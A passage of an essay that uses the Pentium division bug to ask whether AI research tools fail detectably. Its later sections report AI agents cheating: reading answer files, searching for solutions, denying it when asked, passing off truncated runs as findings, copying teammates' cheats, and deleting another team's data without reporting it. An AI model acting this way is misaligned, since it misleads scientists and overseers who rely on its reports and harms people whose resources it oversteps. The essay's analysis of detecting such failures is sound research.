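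Such mistakes happen. Gunton describes a project to verify core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. The project established strong security properties for some parts, but people later discovered gaps. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but complains that people mean very different things when they call a system formally verified. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part will be choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the other cases support their view.

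For proofs, an AI model combined with a checker can be a verified tool in much the same sense as a calculator, so a mathematician could safely lose some skill at filling in the steps. Being able to read a formal statement becomes more important, because the checker can't do that.

This arrangement fits far less of empirical science. A programmer could specify a *t*-test, a standard way of comparing two averages, and have a model prove that its code calculates the test correctly for every dataset. The proof would not show that the biologist should have used a *t*-test, that her blood-pressure readings were accurate, or that the patients who dropped out of her trial resembled those who stayed.

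## How the 1994 Pentium division bug was caught

From its release in 1993, Intel's Pentium processor occasionally gave division results that violated the divider's specification. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College in Virginia, traced the fault in October 1994 while doing research on prime numbers.

### Sums with built-in checks

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The sum of their reciprocals (1/11, 1/13 and so on) approaches a limit that mathematicians know only roughly. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) describes how he tried to estimate it more precisely with a program of about 3,000 lines, which he ran on several personal computers at once. He started in early 1993 and added a Pentium a year later.

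He could not look up the answer, so he built checks into the work:

- The program also counted the primes below certain limits, and other mathematicians had already published some of those counts.
- It calculated each reciprocal in two ways. One used the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which gives about 19 significant digits. The other used software for handling very large whole numbers, which went to 26 decimal places.
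- He could compare results from different machines, most of which had a 486, Intel's previous processor.

The first sign of the bug came on June 13, 1994, when Nicely found that his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published one. He suspected his own program and spent the summer searching it for errors. He found a fault in the Borland compiler, which translated his code into machine instructions, and for some time he believed it explained the disagreement. He rewrote large parts of the program and started running the new version on September 10.

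The compiler fault was real, so he might have stopped there, but his checks were still running. On October 4 he noticed that the Pentium and a 486 gave different sums for the twin primes below a trillion. The gap was orders of magnitude larger than rounding could explain. (He later concluded that the wrong count in June had probably come from the same part of the chip.)

The two ways of calculating reciprocals had not exposed the problem, because their sums differed by less than Nicely expected from rounding. The whole-number software turned out to use floating-point arithmetic for a small part of its work, so the fault had affected both methods. Comparing them was therefore only a partly independent check, and the older computer provided a better one.

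### Tracing the error to the chip

Nicely narrowed the search by trial and error, then by repeatedly halving the range of numbers, until he reached a single pair of twin primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. In *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Coe printed output showing that for 1/824,633,702,441, a 486 gave 1.212659629… × 10⁻¹² and a Pentium gave 1.212659624… × 10⁻¹².

Several things other than the processor could have caused this, and Nicely eliminated them over the following weeks.

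| Possible cause | How Nicely ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The error also appeared in another programming language and in a spreadsheet |
| The motherboard | A colleague's Pentium, with a motherboard from another manufacturer, made the same error |
| The PCI bus, which carries data between parts of the computer | A 486 with a PCI bus divided correctly |
| A defect in one or two machines | A third Pentium, on display in an office-supply store, made the same error |

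The error also disappeared when he switched off the Pentium's floating-point unit. He had tried this earlier and been misled when the error remained, apparently because he had not switched the unit off properly. By October 22 he was certain the fault was in the chip.

### How the Pentium divides

The 486 computed one binary digit of a quotient per step. Intel wanted the Pentium to be faster, so it chose a method called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who each invented it in the late 1950s. The Pentium's version works in base 4, so it produces two binary digits per step.

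The hard part of long division is guessing each digit correctly. SRT allows negative digits, so later digits can correct a guess that is slightly wrong. This also works in base 10. To divide 551 by 19, you would normally say 19 goes into 55 twice, leaving 17, and then into 171 nine times, which gives 29. Suppose you guess 3 instead of 2. Then 55 − 57 leaves −2, and bringing down the 1 makes −20 + 1, or −19. The next digit is −1, so the answer is 30 − 1, which is still 29.

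The Pentium builds each quotient from the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each digit only has to be close, so the chip can look it up in a table, using the first seven binary digits of the remainder and the first four of the divisor. The table therefore has 2¹¹, or 2,048, entries.

Later digits can correct a wrong digit only up to a limit. The largest quotient these digits can express is 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3, so the remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor. Five entries near that limit should have held 2 but held 0. When the chip read one of them, it subtracted nothing and then multiplied the remainder by 4 for the next step, leaving a remainder nearly 11 times the divisor. No later digits could correct an error that large. Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, says it is a popular misconception that SRT can correct such mistakes.

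### Coe's example

The best-known example came from Tim Coe, a chip designer in California. On November 4 a German programmer, Andreas Kaiser, had posted 23 numbers whose reciprocals his Pentium got wrong, out of about 25 billion he tested. Coe wrote them out in binary, noticed a pattern, and worked out from it how the divider must operate. He used this model to predict that a Pentium would get 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 badly wrong. He did not own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer store and tried the division in the Windows calculator on a demonstration machine.

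| Calculation | Correct result | Flawed Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | 1.333820449… | 1.333739068… |
| That quotient × 3,145,727 | 4,195,835 | 4,195,579 |
| 4,195,835 minus the line above | 0 | 256 |

The division shows the bad entry at work. The chip first scales both numbers to lie between 1 and 2, so it divides 1.000365 by 1.4999995 and doubles the result. The first eight base-4 digits are 1, then −1 six times, then 2. They are correct, and they bring the doubled total to

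2 × (1 − 1/4 − 1/16 − … − 1/4⁶ + 2/4⁷) ≈ 1.333740

The next three digits should all be 2, which raises the total to 1.333820. At the ninth digit, however, the Pentium read 0 from a bad entry. Its next three digits were 0, 0 and −1, so the total stayed at about 1.33374.

This is about the worst error the fault could cause in a single division. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* puts it at 61 parts per million. A bookkeeper might never notice that, but it is more than ten orders of magnitude larger than the error ordinary double-precision arithmetic should produce.

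### Why the table was wrong

Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* quotes Intel's explanation that engineers had generated the table correctly but that a script for copying it into the hardware left out a few entries. Halfhill (1995) adds in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* that nobody checked the copy.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope, reconstructed the table from its transistors, and reached a different conclusion. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of which are harmless because the chip never reaches them. All 16 lie along the table's upper edge, which follows the wrong mathematical line. The Pentium uses a fast form of addition that can slightly underestimate the remainder, so the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8. They also lowered the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was.

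Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected from the pattern of wrong answers that a misplaced boundary had left entries out of the table. This is more convincing than Intel's explanation that a script had copied the table incorrectly, since a copying error would be unlikely to remove exactly the entries that a misplaced boundary removes. Shirriff suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading, because the "script" may have been the program that calculated the table.

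If the script had miscopied a correct table, comparing the chip with the original table would have revealed the fault. The Pentium had a circuit for testing whether its table held the intended values. But if the intended values were wrong, as Shirriff argues, the chip would have passed that test, and engineers could have found the mistake only by checking the table against the rules of division.

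Random testing was unlikely to help either. Edelman shows that the chip can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor has six consecutive 1s in particular binary places. Shirriff points out that the errors were rare enough for Intel to miss before it sold the chip, but common enough for a customer to notice.

### What Intel knew before Nicely

Intel had found the fault in its own tests by June 1994. It corrected the design for later chips but did not tell its customers. Nicely complains that it also did not warn its support staff to pass on reports from outside. He called them on October 24, and six days later he had only an informal acknowledgment that they had reproduced the error.

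On October 30 Nicely emailed about a dozen people and magazines, asking them to test other Pentiums. One recipient forwarded the message to Richard Smith of the software company Phar Lap, who posted it on a public forum, and about ten people confirmed the error within roughly a day. Intel then contacted Nicely and sent him corrected chips, which arrived on November 3. The trade press ran the story four days later. According to *Pentium Crosses the Great Divide*, in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, an Intel spokesman said that the fault "doesn't even qualify as an errata".

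Nicely knew more about the fault than anyone else outside Intel, but from November 10 to 22 he referred all questions to the company. He had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Intel, which was considering him for consulting work. He also took his files off the college's server. He later said he had misread the agreement, and Intel told him he was free to discuss his earlier work. His silence made little difference by then, because he had already published numbers that anyone with a Pentium could try.

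At first, Intel replaced chips only for customers who could persuade its staff that they needed the accuracy. IBM suspended sales of its Pentium computers on December 12, and on December 20 Intel agreed to replace any flawed chip on request. In January it announced a charge of $475 million.

### The dispute over how much it mattered

Intel and IBM published estimates of how often a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer. The figures below come from IBM (1994), which restated Intel's reasoning before giving its own.

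| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

IBM's estimate of the error rate was 90 times Intel's, but its estimate of the number of divisions was 4,200 times Intel's. The companies therefore disagreed mostly about how people use spreadsheets, and better knowledge of the chip would not have settled that.

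IBM had a reasonable argument about the error rate. Intel assumed that all combinations of binary digits were equally likely, but the divisors that could trigger the bug include numbers slightly below 3, 9 or 15, which everyday arithmetic produces. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 should be 3, but a computer can't store either number exactly and may get a result just under 3. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million. The risk therefore depended heavily on the numbers being divided, though few spreadsheets consist mainly of numbers like the ones Pratt tested, such as 8.999999.

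IBM's estimate of the number of divisions is harder to defend. IBM assumed that someone spends 15 minutes a day recalculating without pause, at about 5,000 divisions a second. Gwennap objects in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that a recalculation usually takes a fraction of a second and mostly repeats earlier divisions, which give the same answers as before. He also notes that IBM sold processors that competed with Intel's.

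Intel had an interest in a low estimate, but other evidence supports its figure. The company examined 510 of its internal spreadsheets and said the results confirmed its estimate. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), an archived note from the makers of the mathematics program Mathematica, says their large set of routine tests had found no natural case of the bug. Nicely considered Intel's estimate somewhat optimistic but much closer to the truth than IBM's. He thought that fewer than 1% of users would ever be affected and that replacing all the chips was a waste of money.

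For a few people the risk was much greater. Gwennap estimated that an engineer whose programs did 100 million divisions a day could expect an error about every three months, and that a mathematician doing 9 billion a day could expect one daily. He advised such mathematicians to treat their past Pentium results as suspect. He was most worried that the chip gave no warning of its errors. Windows programs failed far more often, but users usually knew because the programs crashed.

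### Proving that dividers work

Pratt drew two lessons for engineers. If they believe the chip can never reach certain table entries, they won't write tests for those entries, so their tests can't reveal the mistake. A proof checked only by hand can also give them false confidence. Some people claimed that Intel had relied on a mistaken proof of this kind. Shirriff rejects one version of that story because it wrongly assumes that the 486 used a similar table.

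The repair work soon showed why a proof was worth having. Coe joined a group that included Intel engineers and Cleve Moler of the mathematical software company MathWorks. They wrote a program that checked each divisor before the chip used it and, if the divisor looked dangerous, multiplied both numbers by 15/16, which leaves the quotient unchanged but avoids the bad entries. Coe's experiments suggested that every dangerous divisor had at least eight 1s in a row at a certain place. The group wanted a proof before relying on this, but Coe and the mathematician Peter Tang could prove only that every dangerous divisor had at least six. Coe then found a division that went wrong even though its divisor didn't have the eight 1s, so a program based on his experiments alone would have missed it.

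A proof can cover every division because SRT depends on one condition, that the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of the divisor in size. If each reachable table entry preserves that condition, it holds at every step for any numbers. Someone can therefore check 2,048 entries and the reasoning that connects them instead of testing an astronomical number of divisions. Edelman describes a program by Randal Bryant that checks SRT tables this way. The program must account for which entries the chip can reach, or it may reject a table that works.

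Other researchers extended these methods. In 1996 Clarke, Khaira and Zhao published an automatic technique for verifying dividers like the Pentium's. In 1999 Ruess, Shankar and Srivas published a paper that used a theorem prover to verify SRT division (Indiana University reading list, 2011). Intel used formal verification extensively on the Pentium 4 and found several bugs that could have led to another recall. Formal verification became Intel's main method of validation with Nehalem, a 2008 processor design.

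These proofs concern designs, so they can't rule out a damaged chip or a faulty memory module. Nicely recommended doing any critical calculation in two entirely different ways, preferably on different kinds of computer.

### What each side can claim

The Pentium case gives the calculator objection a good deal of support. About a million people used the chip for more than a year without reporting a wrong answer, and very few of them would have been better off dividing by hand. When one user found the fault, others could confirm it within minutes, because they knew the right answer and the same division went wrong every time on every flawed chip. Intel could then correct the design, and programmers could protect people who still had the old chips.

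The lack of reports from those million users is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because someone who never checks a quotient won't report a wrong one. Nicely remarked that either the error didn't matter to almost all of these users or almost all of them were "extremely sloppy in their work". Better evidence that the fault was rare comes from people who looked for it, such as Intel and the makers of Mathematica.

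Critics can point out that the discovery depended heavily on one person's unusual habits. Nicely had published counts to compare with, and he spent four months pursuing a discrepancy that he could have blamed on his compiler. He also still had 486s. If he had used only Pentiums, they would all have given the same wrong reciprocals, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. Intel's engineers also had the skill to find the fault, but that did not protect customers while the company kept quiet about it.

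Nicely caught the fault by designing checks and tracing errors, which did not require him to be good at long division. Multiplying back is enough to expose the error in Coe's example. But explaining the fault and working around it required a deep understanding of division, which Coe had because he designed such circuits for a living. So the case supports letting most people give up a skill like long division, provided that some people know the method in depth and others keep testing the results.

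Nicely's habit of checking was useful beyond this fault. He reported that he later encountered more than fifty other machine errors, most from causes such as bad memory chips and disk failures. In several cases, he suspected nothing until a second computer gave a different answer.

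## Whether failures of AI research tools can be detected

Once Nicely had traced his trouble to a single division, anyone with a Pentium could confirm the error within minutes. A scientist who suspects that an AI research tool has made a mistake often has a harder time confirming it. How much harder it is matters because the second condition for a harmless loss is that the tool's failures are detectable.

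### A faulty chip compared with an AI research tool

The table compares the flawed Pentium with an AI research tool, such as an agent that analyzes a biologist's data.

| Feature | Flawed Pentium | AI research tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer | Yes, under the IEEE 754 standard | For proofs and some code, but often not for data analyses or reviews |
| Same output each time | Yes | Not usually |
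| Reproduction by others | In minutes, on any flawed chip | Only if the prompt, files and model version are still available |
| Independent second tool | Yes, an older processor | Partly, because different models share some errors |
| Visible sign of error | No | Rarely, and the output may wrongly state that the work is sound |

Research questions can lack an agreed answer even without AI. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of soccer matches and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If an AI tool had found no significant effect, its result would have differed from that of most teams, but nobody could have called it an error in the way Nicely could call a quotient wrong.

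Human judgment also varies. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study of 28 graders in computing courses who hardly agreed with one another despite sharing a rubric, and were inconsistent even when regrading their own work. Holding variation against AI tools alone is therefore unfair.

Variation in an AI tool's answers can help users detect errors. If the tool gives two different answers to a question with only one right answer, the user knows that at least one is wrong. Running the same division twice on a Pentium could never expose the fault, because the chip gave the same wrong answer both times. Errors that an AI model makes every time are likewise the hardest to catch by repeating a question.

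An AI tool's error can also be difficult to reproduce because the developer may have replaced the model. In that case, a saved log of the tool's commands and results is more useful than another run, because a colleague can use it to see where the analysis went wrong.

The Pentium gave no sign of its errors either, but a model can produce a wrong result along with an assurance that it followed the instructions. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks given by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most did not admit it when asked. Reading a model's written reasoning may not help either, because it can leave out shortcuts the model took.

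### Errors in everyday research work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of those standards on average.

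Newer models did better in November, but none of the six models in that round met the staff standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

These scores show how often the work was inadequate, but not whether anyone would notice. Some faults were obvious. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into a chart that anyone who looked at it could see it was hard to read.

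Another fault from the same round was much easier to miss. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Someone who read only the conclusion would have had no particular reason to doubt it. The raw results showed many blanks, and anyone who had run such experiments would probably have checked the limit first on seeing them.

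Asking the model to review its own work might not have helped. In the November round, Hong found that models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

Epoch also offloaded one task sensibly. It removed basic chart-making from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. This is fairly close to how people use calculators, since the staff had tested the tool on the task they handed over and a bad chart is easy to spot.

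### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

Scientists might hope to check an AI tool by trying it on easy questions and then trusting it with similar ones. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well success on one easy question carries over to the next in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and 18 models answered them repeatedly.

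The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a family, the average for those five dropped to 85.8%. One of the other models scored 18.6%. Even very accurate models can fail this stricter test because small error rates add up. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

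Each family of easy questions started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail on simple tasks in general.

The best five models could solve every family if they had four tries, which is the most encouraging result for detection. Their mistakes were therefore mostly lapses, and asking again would have exposed many of them. A scientist can automate this check by running an analysis several times and looking into any disagreement. But repetition costs money, and people are less likely to do it when the tool is nearly always right. It also doesn't expose mistakes that a model makes consistently.

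Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text. So a laboratory that uses a model to read values off graphs or count cells in photographs should test it on those tasks, even if it does well at algebra.

### Cheating to pass a check

Suppose the only test for a sorting program gives it the list 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. An agent could pass by writing a program that returns 1, 2, 3 whatever list it receives. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, because the agent passes the test without doing the work people wanted.

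How often models cheat varies widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a security company, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, puts the highest rate at 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

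Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so a scientist can't assume that the same percentages apply to an analysis of blood pressure. But one model cheated almost eighty times as often as another, so a good record for one AI tool is poor evidence about other tools.

Cheating is hard to detect because a cheat and an honest solution get the same passing mark. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited the records of all 1,518 runs in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time under ordinary instructions, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from files belonging to the test system. Earlier audits had reported far less cheating, including one that found it in 0.3% of logs. Those audits covered different runs, so the gap doesn't prove that they missed anything,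 but it does suggest that estimates depend on how and where people look.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. For four models, an instruction against cheating increased the cheating rate.

A more dependable precaution is to keep some tests where the agent can't see or reach them. The program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would fail a hidden test that used the list 9, 7, 8. Somebody still has to think of tests that would catch honest mistakes, and that takes an understanding of the problem.

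### Whether a second model is an independent check

One way to catch a model's errors is to have another model look for them. A similar check worked when Nicely compared his Pentium with a 486, because the older processor did not have the fault. Two AI models may be more likely to share faults, since developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options in a four-option question would match 33% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company and, more worryingly, between larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

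Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

Both studies used questions with fixed answers and models that newer ones have since surpassed. Some of the agreement between models may come from tempting wrong options, which people choose too. The results don't show how likely one current model is to miss another's faulty analysis, but they do make it unsafe to assume that the two will fail independently.

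A second checker catches fewer of the errors that the first missed if the two share weaknesses. Suppose a set of analyses contains 100 errors, and each checker finds 80 of them. If the checkers fail independently, the second will miss 20% of the 20 errors that the first missed, so 4 will get past both. If they share weaknesses and the second misses half of those 20, 10 will get past both.

| | Found by each checker | Found by both | Found by at least one | Missed by both | Estimated to be missed by both |
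|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80 | 64 | 96 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared errors | 80 | 70 | 90 | 10 | About 1 |

The last column estimates how many errors remain, using a method available to proofreaders. In the first row, the second checker found 64 of the 80 errors that the first one found, which suggests that it finds 80% of all errors. It found 80 errors overall, so there should be about 100 in total, of which 4 remain undetected. In the second row, it found 70 of the first checker's 80, which suggests a rate of 87.5% and a total of about 91. The two checkers found 90 between them, so about one error seems to remain when 10 actually do. When checkers miss the same errors, more errors go undetected and the estimate of how many remain is too low.

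This difference could decide whether a tool is worth using. In the expected-loss model, with the other numbers set for careful users, offloading was worthwhile only if people caught at least about 94% of the errors. Two independent checkers would meet that threshold by catching 96%, but the pair with shared errors would catch only 90%.

People share errors as well. For a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs to the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. Most programs were very reliable, but tests on which several programs failed were far more common than they would have been if the errors had been independent. Some inputs were hard to handle correctly. Replacing the second model with a second person therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

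A checker is even less independent if it sees the work it is supposed to check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions. When the record was still empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% after an AI reviewer had rejected one. If several agents share a workspace, a laboratory can't count their agreement as separate confirmations.

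Seeing the AI's answer first can also influence the person checking it. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* describes a 2021 Harvard experiment on ways to slow people down. One design made users commit to an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, and another made them wait for the suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but users gave the most effective ones the worst ratings. Scientists who choose their own software may therefore not choose the kind that helps them catch mistakes.

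The biologist can get a more independent check by giving the second model only the question and the raw data, then comparing its result with the first model's. Better still, she could invent a dataset in which the drug lowers blood pressure by exactly 5 units and run the first model's code on it. If the code returns 9, she knows something is wrong without having to trust either model. This test checks only the calculation and can't show whether the real patients in the two groups were comparable.

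### Mistakes that AI found and people missed

A fair case against AI tools has to include the errors that people miss. In a 2008 study of peer review, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several papers and sent these to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On the first paper, the reviewers caught fewer than three of the nine on average, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3 in the expected-loss model.

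A 2024 paper on flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils contained an arithmetic error that a person spotted after publication. The safe daily limit for a 60-kilogram adult was 60 times 7,000 nanograms, which the paper gave as 42,000 instead of 420,000. The estimated intake of 34,700 nanograms therefore looked close to the limit when it was less than a tenth of it, and news media around the world warned people about their utensils. Gibney (2025) reports in *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers*, a Nature article, that researchers then showed an AI model could have found the error in seconds.

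In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to systematically search papers from leading AI conferences and journals for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. Experts examined 316 of the suspected errors and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor, but authors, reviewers and editors had let all of them through. At one major conference, the average number of suspected errors per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

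This is strong evidence that AI can improve detection, and it supports the defenders of offloading. When a model reports an error in a multiplication, a scientist can redo the multiplication instead of trusting the model. False alarms waste time but do little other harm. AI can therefore be useful for finding errors well before it is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

The evidence is weaker on how many errors such a tool misses. If a model finds nothing wrong with a paper, a scientist can't conclude that the paper is sound unless she knows what share of errors the model usually finds. Son and colleagues measured that share in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), using 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model at the time found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Current models would probably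 do much better.

AI is good at finding mistakes that someone can confirm by reading the paper, such as a sum that doesn't add up. It is less clear how well AI finds mistakes that depend on something left out of the paper, such as patients who dropped out of a trial.

### A verdict for each kind of research task

Whether people can detect an AI tool's failures depends more on the task than on the model. Mol (2026) observes in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that models seem most capable in fields where even the hardest questions have verifiably correct answers, such as programming and mathematics. He attributes this to developers training them by rewarding answers that pass a check. If so, AI tools tend to be strongest where people can most easily catch their mistakes, and their success there is a poor guide to how well they perform in other fields.

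| Task | Is the tool verified? | Are its failures detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes, when a proof assistant checks the output | Yes, except for a mistake in the statement |
| Code with tests | Partly, for the cases that the tests cover | Usually, if some tests are out of the agent's reach |
| Structure prediction | Yes, for the kinds of protein that people have tested | Often, from confidence scores and experiments |
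| Data analysis | Rarely, except for routine analyses | Errors in calculation usually are, but poor choices often are not |
| Literature synthesis | No | False references are, but omissions and overstatements often are not |

Formal proof is the closest match to the calculator, because a proof assistant checks every step. Someone still has to read the formal statement to make sure it matches the intended claim.

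When an AI agent writes code, passing tests is good evidence that the code works on the inputs they cover, provided the agent had no chance to cheat. The evidence is much weaker if the agent could see the tests or wrote them itself. The tests also have to reflect the scientific problem. If the programmer assumed Celsius but the sensor recorded Fahrenheit, code that converts correctly from Celsius will pass its tests and still give wrong results.

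Even some of AlphaFold's very confident predictions of protein structure are wrong, so scientists have to confirm the ones that matter. They can do this with laboratory experiments, which don't share the model's errors. Experiments can also catch failures in protein design, a related task. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that a laboratory made and tested 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2, and that 35 attached to their targets. An 11% success rate would be terrible for a calculator, but it is useful here because the experiment identifies the 287 failures.

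**Data analysis.** A laboratory can verify a tool for an analysis it repeats every week by comparing the results with known answers. A new analysis may have no known answers to compare with. Rerunning the code can catch a miscalculated average, but a badly chosen comparison will produce the same misleading number every time. Rerunning the code would also not have caught GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the output limit, because its figures were accurate but its explanation of them was wrong. To catch such mistakes, someone has to know how these experiments go wrong and look at more than the summary.

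When an AI tool summarizes the literature, a reader can check whether each reference exists and supports the claim, but overstatements and missing studies are harder to detect. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to generalize too broadly, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. Newer models may do this less, but a reader still has to go back to the original paper to catch an overstatement, and has to know the field already or repeat the search to notice a missing study.

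## Whether fallback skill must exist in every scientist or only in some

A scientist who can't tell what an AI summary of a field leaves out could ask a specialist who can. The person using the tool doesn't need to have the fallback skill, and scientists already rely on specialists for most of what they believe.

### Why scientists have to trust specialists

The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends relying on evidence that other people have. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer but does not have the evidence himself. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them.

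Hardwig concludes that a layperson can rationally believe something because an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson needs good reasons to think the expert has done the research, but may be unable to do it, judge it or even understand it. People who tried to settle every question for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics article with 99 authors. Making the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. According to one of the physicists, many of the authors would not know where a given number in the article came from. All 99 were experimenters, so none could have made the changes to theory that the results might require, and most theorists could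 not have run the experiment.

If good science already works this way, it seems unreasonable to demand that every biologist be able to redo an AI tool's statistics. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. If every specialist in a field accepts an AI tool's analysis because the others do, the chain never reaches such a person.

### Keeping some people on the weaker method

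A community may also need people who work differently from the rest. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find a molecule's structure. They can use X-rays or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If every chemist therefore uses X-rays, nobody builds models, and the community fails if the X-ray method fails.

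In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* is how quickly extra people help. He assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. Suppose there are 100 chemists, *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and *k* is 0.1 for both. (These numbers are invented.)

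| Using X-rays | Building models | Chance that someone finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 53 | 47 | 89.4% |
| 68 | 32 | 88.7% |

The second row shows the best possible division. The third shows the division the chemists would reach if they cared only about winning a prize for the discovery, because some would move to the less crowded method to improve their own chances. Kitcher argues that ambition can serve the community better than purely rational choices by individuals.

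Similarly, a field where almost everyone uses AI tools could benefit from a few groups that work without them, even if those groups usually do worse. But ambition probably wouldn't produce such groups, because a laboratory that redoes an AI tool's analysis by hand and finds nothing wrong will win very little, whereas a chemist who builds models might win the prize.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. One person who switches to such a method gains nothing, so all of a large community can get stuck using the other method. He suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by switching their whole group at once. If fallback skill needs a critical mass of people, directors or funders will probably have to create groups that maintain it.

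### What every user needs to notice

Hardwig says that scientists don't repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it". So somebody has to notice the problem first, and often only the person using the tool can. Suppose a clinic changed its blood-pressure monitors halfway through the biologist's trial, and the AI tool compared readings from before and after the change. Even a brilliant statistician would have no reason to suspect this from the data file alone.

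Hardwig argues that a layperson who asks the right questions might expose the more obvious quacks, but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor was incompetent. If Hardwig is right, requiring every user to be able to catch errors amounts to requiring every user to be an expert.

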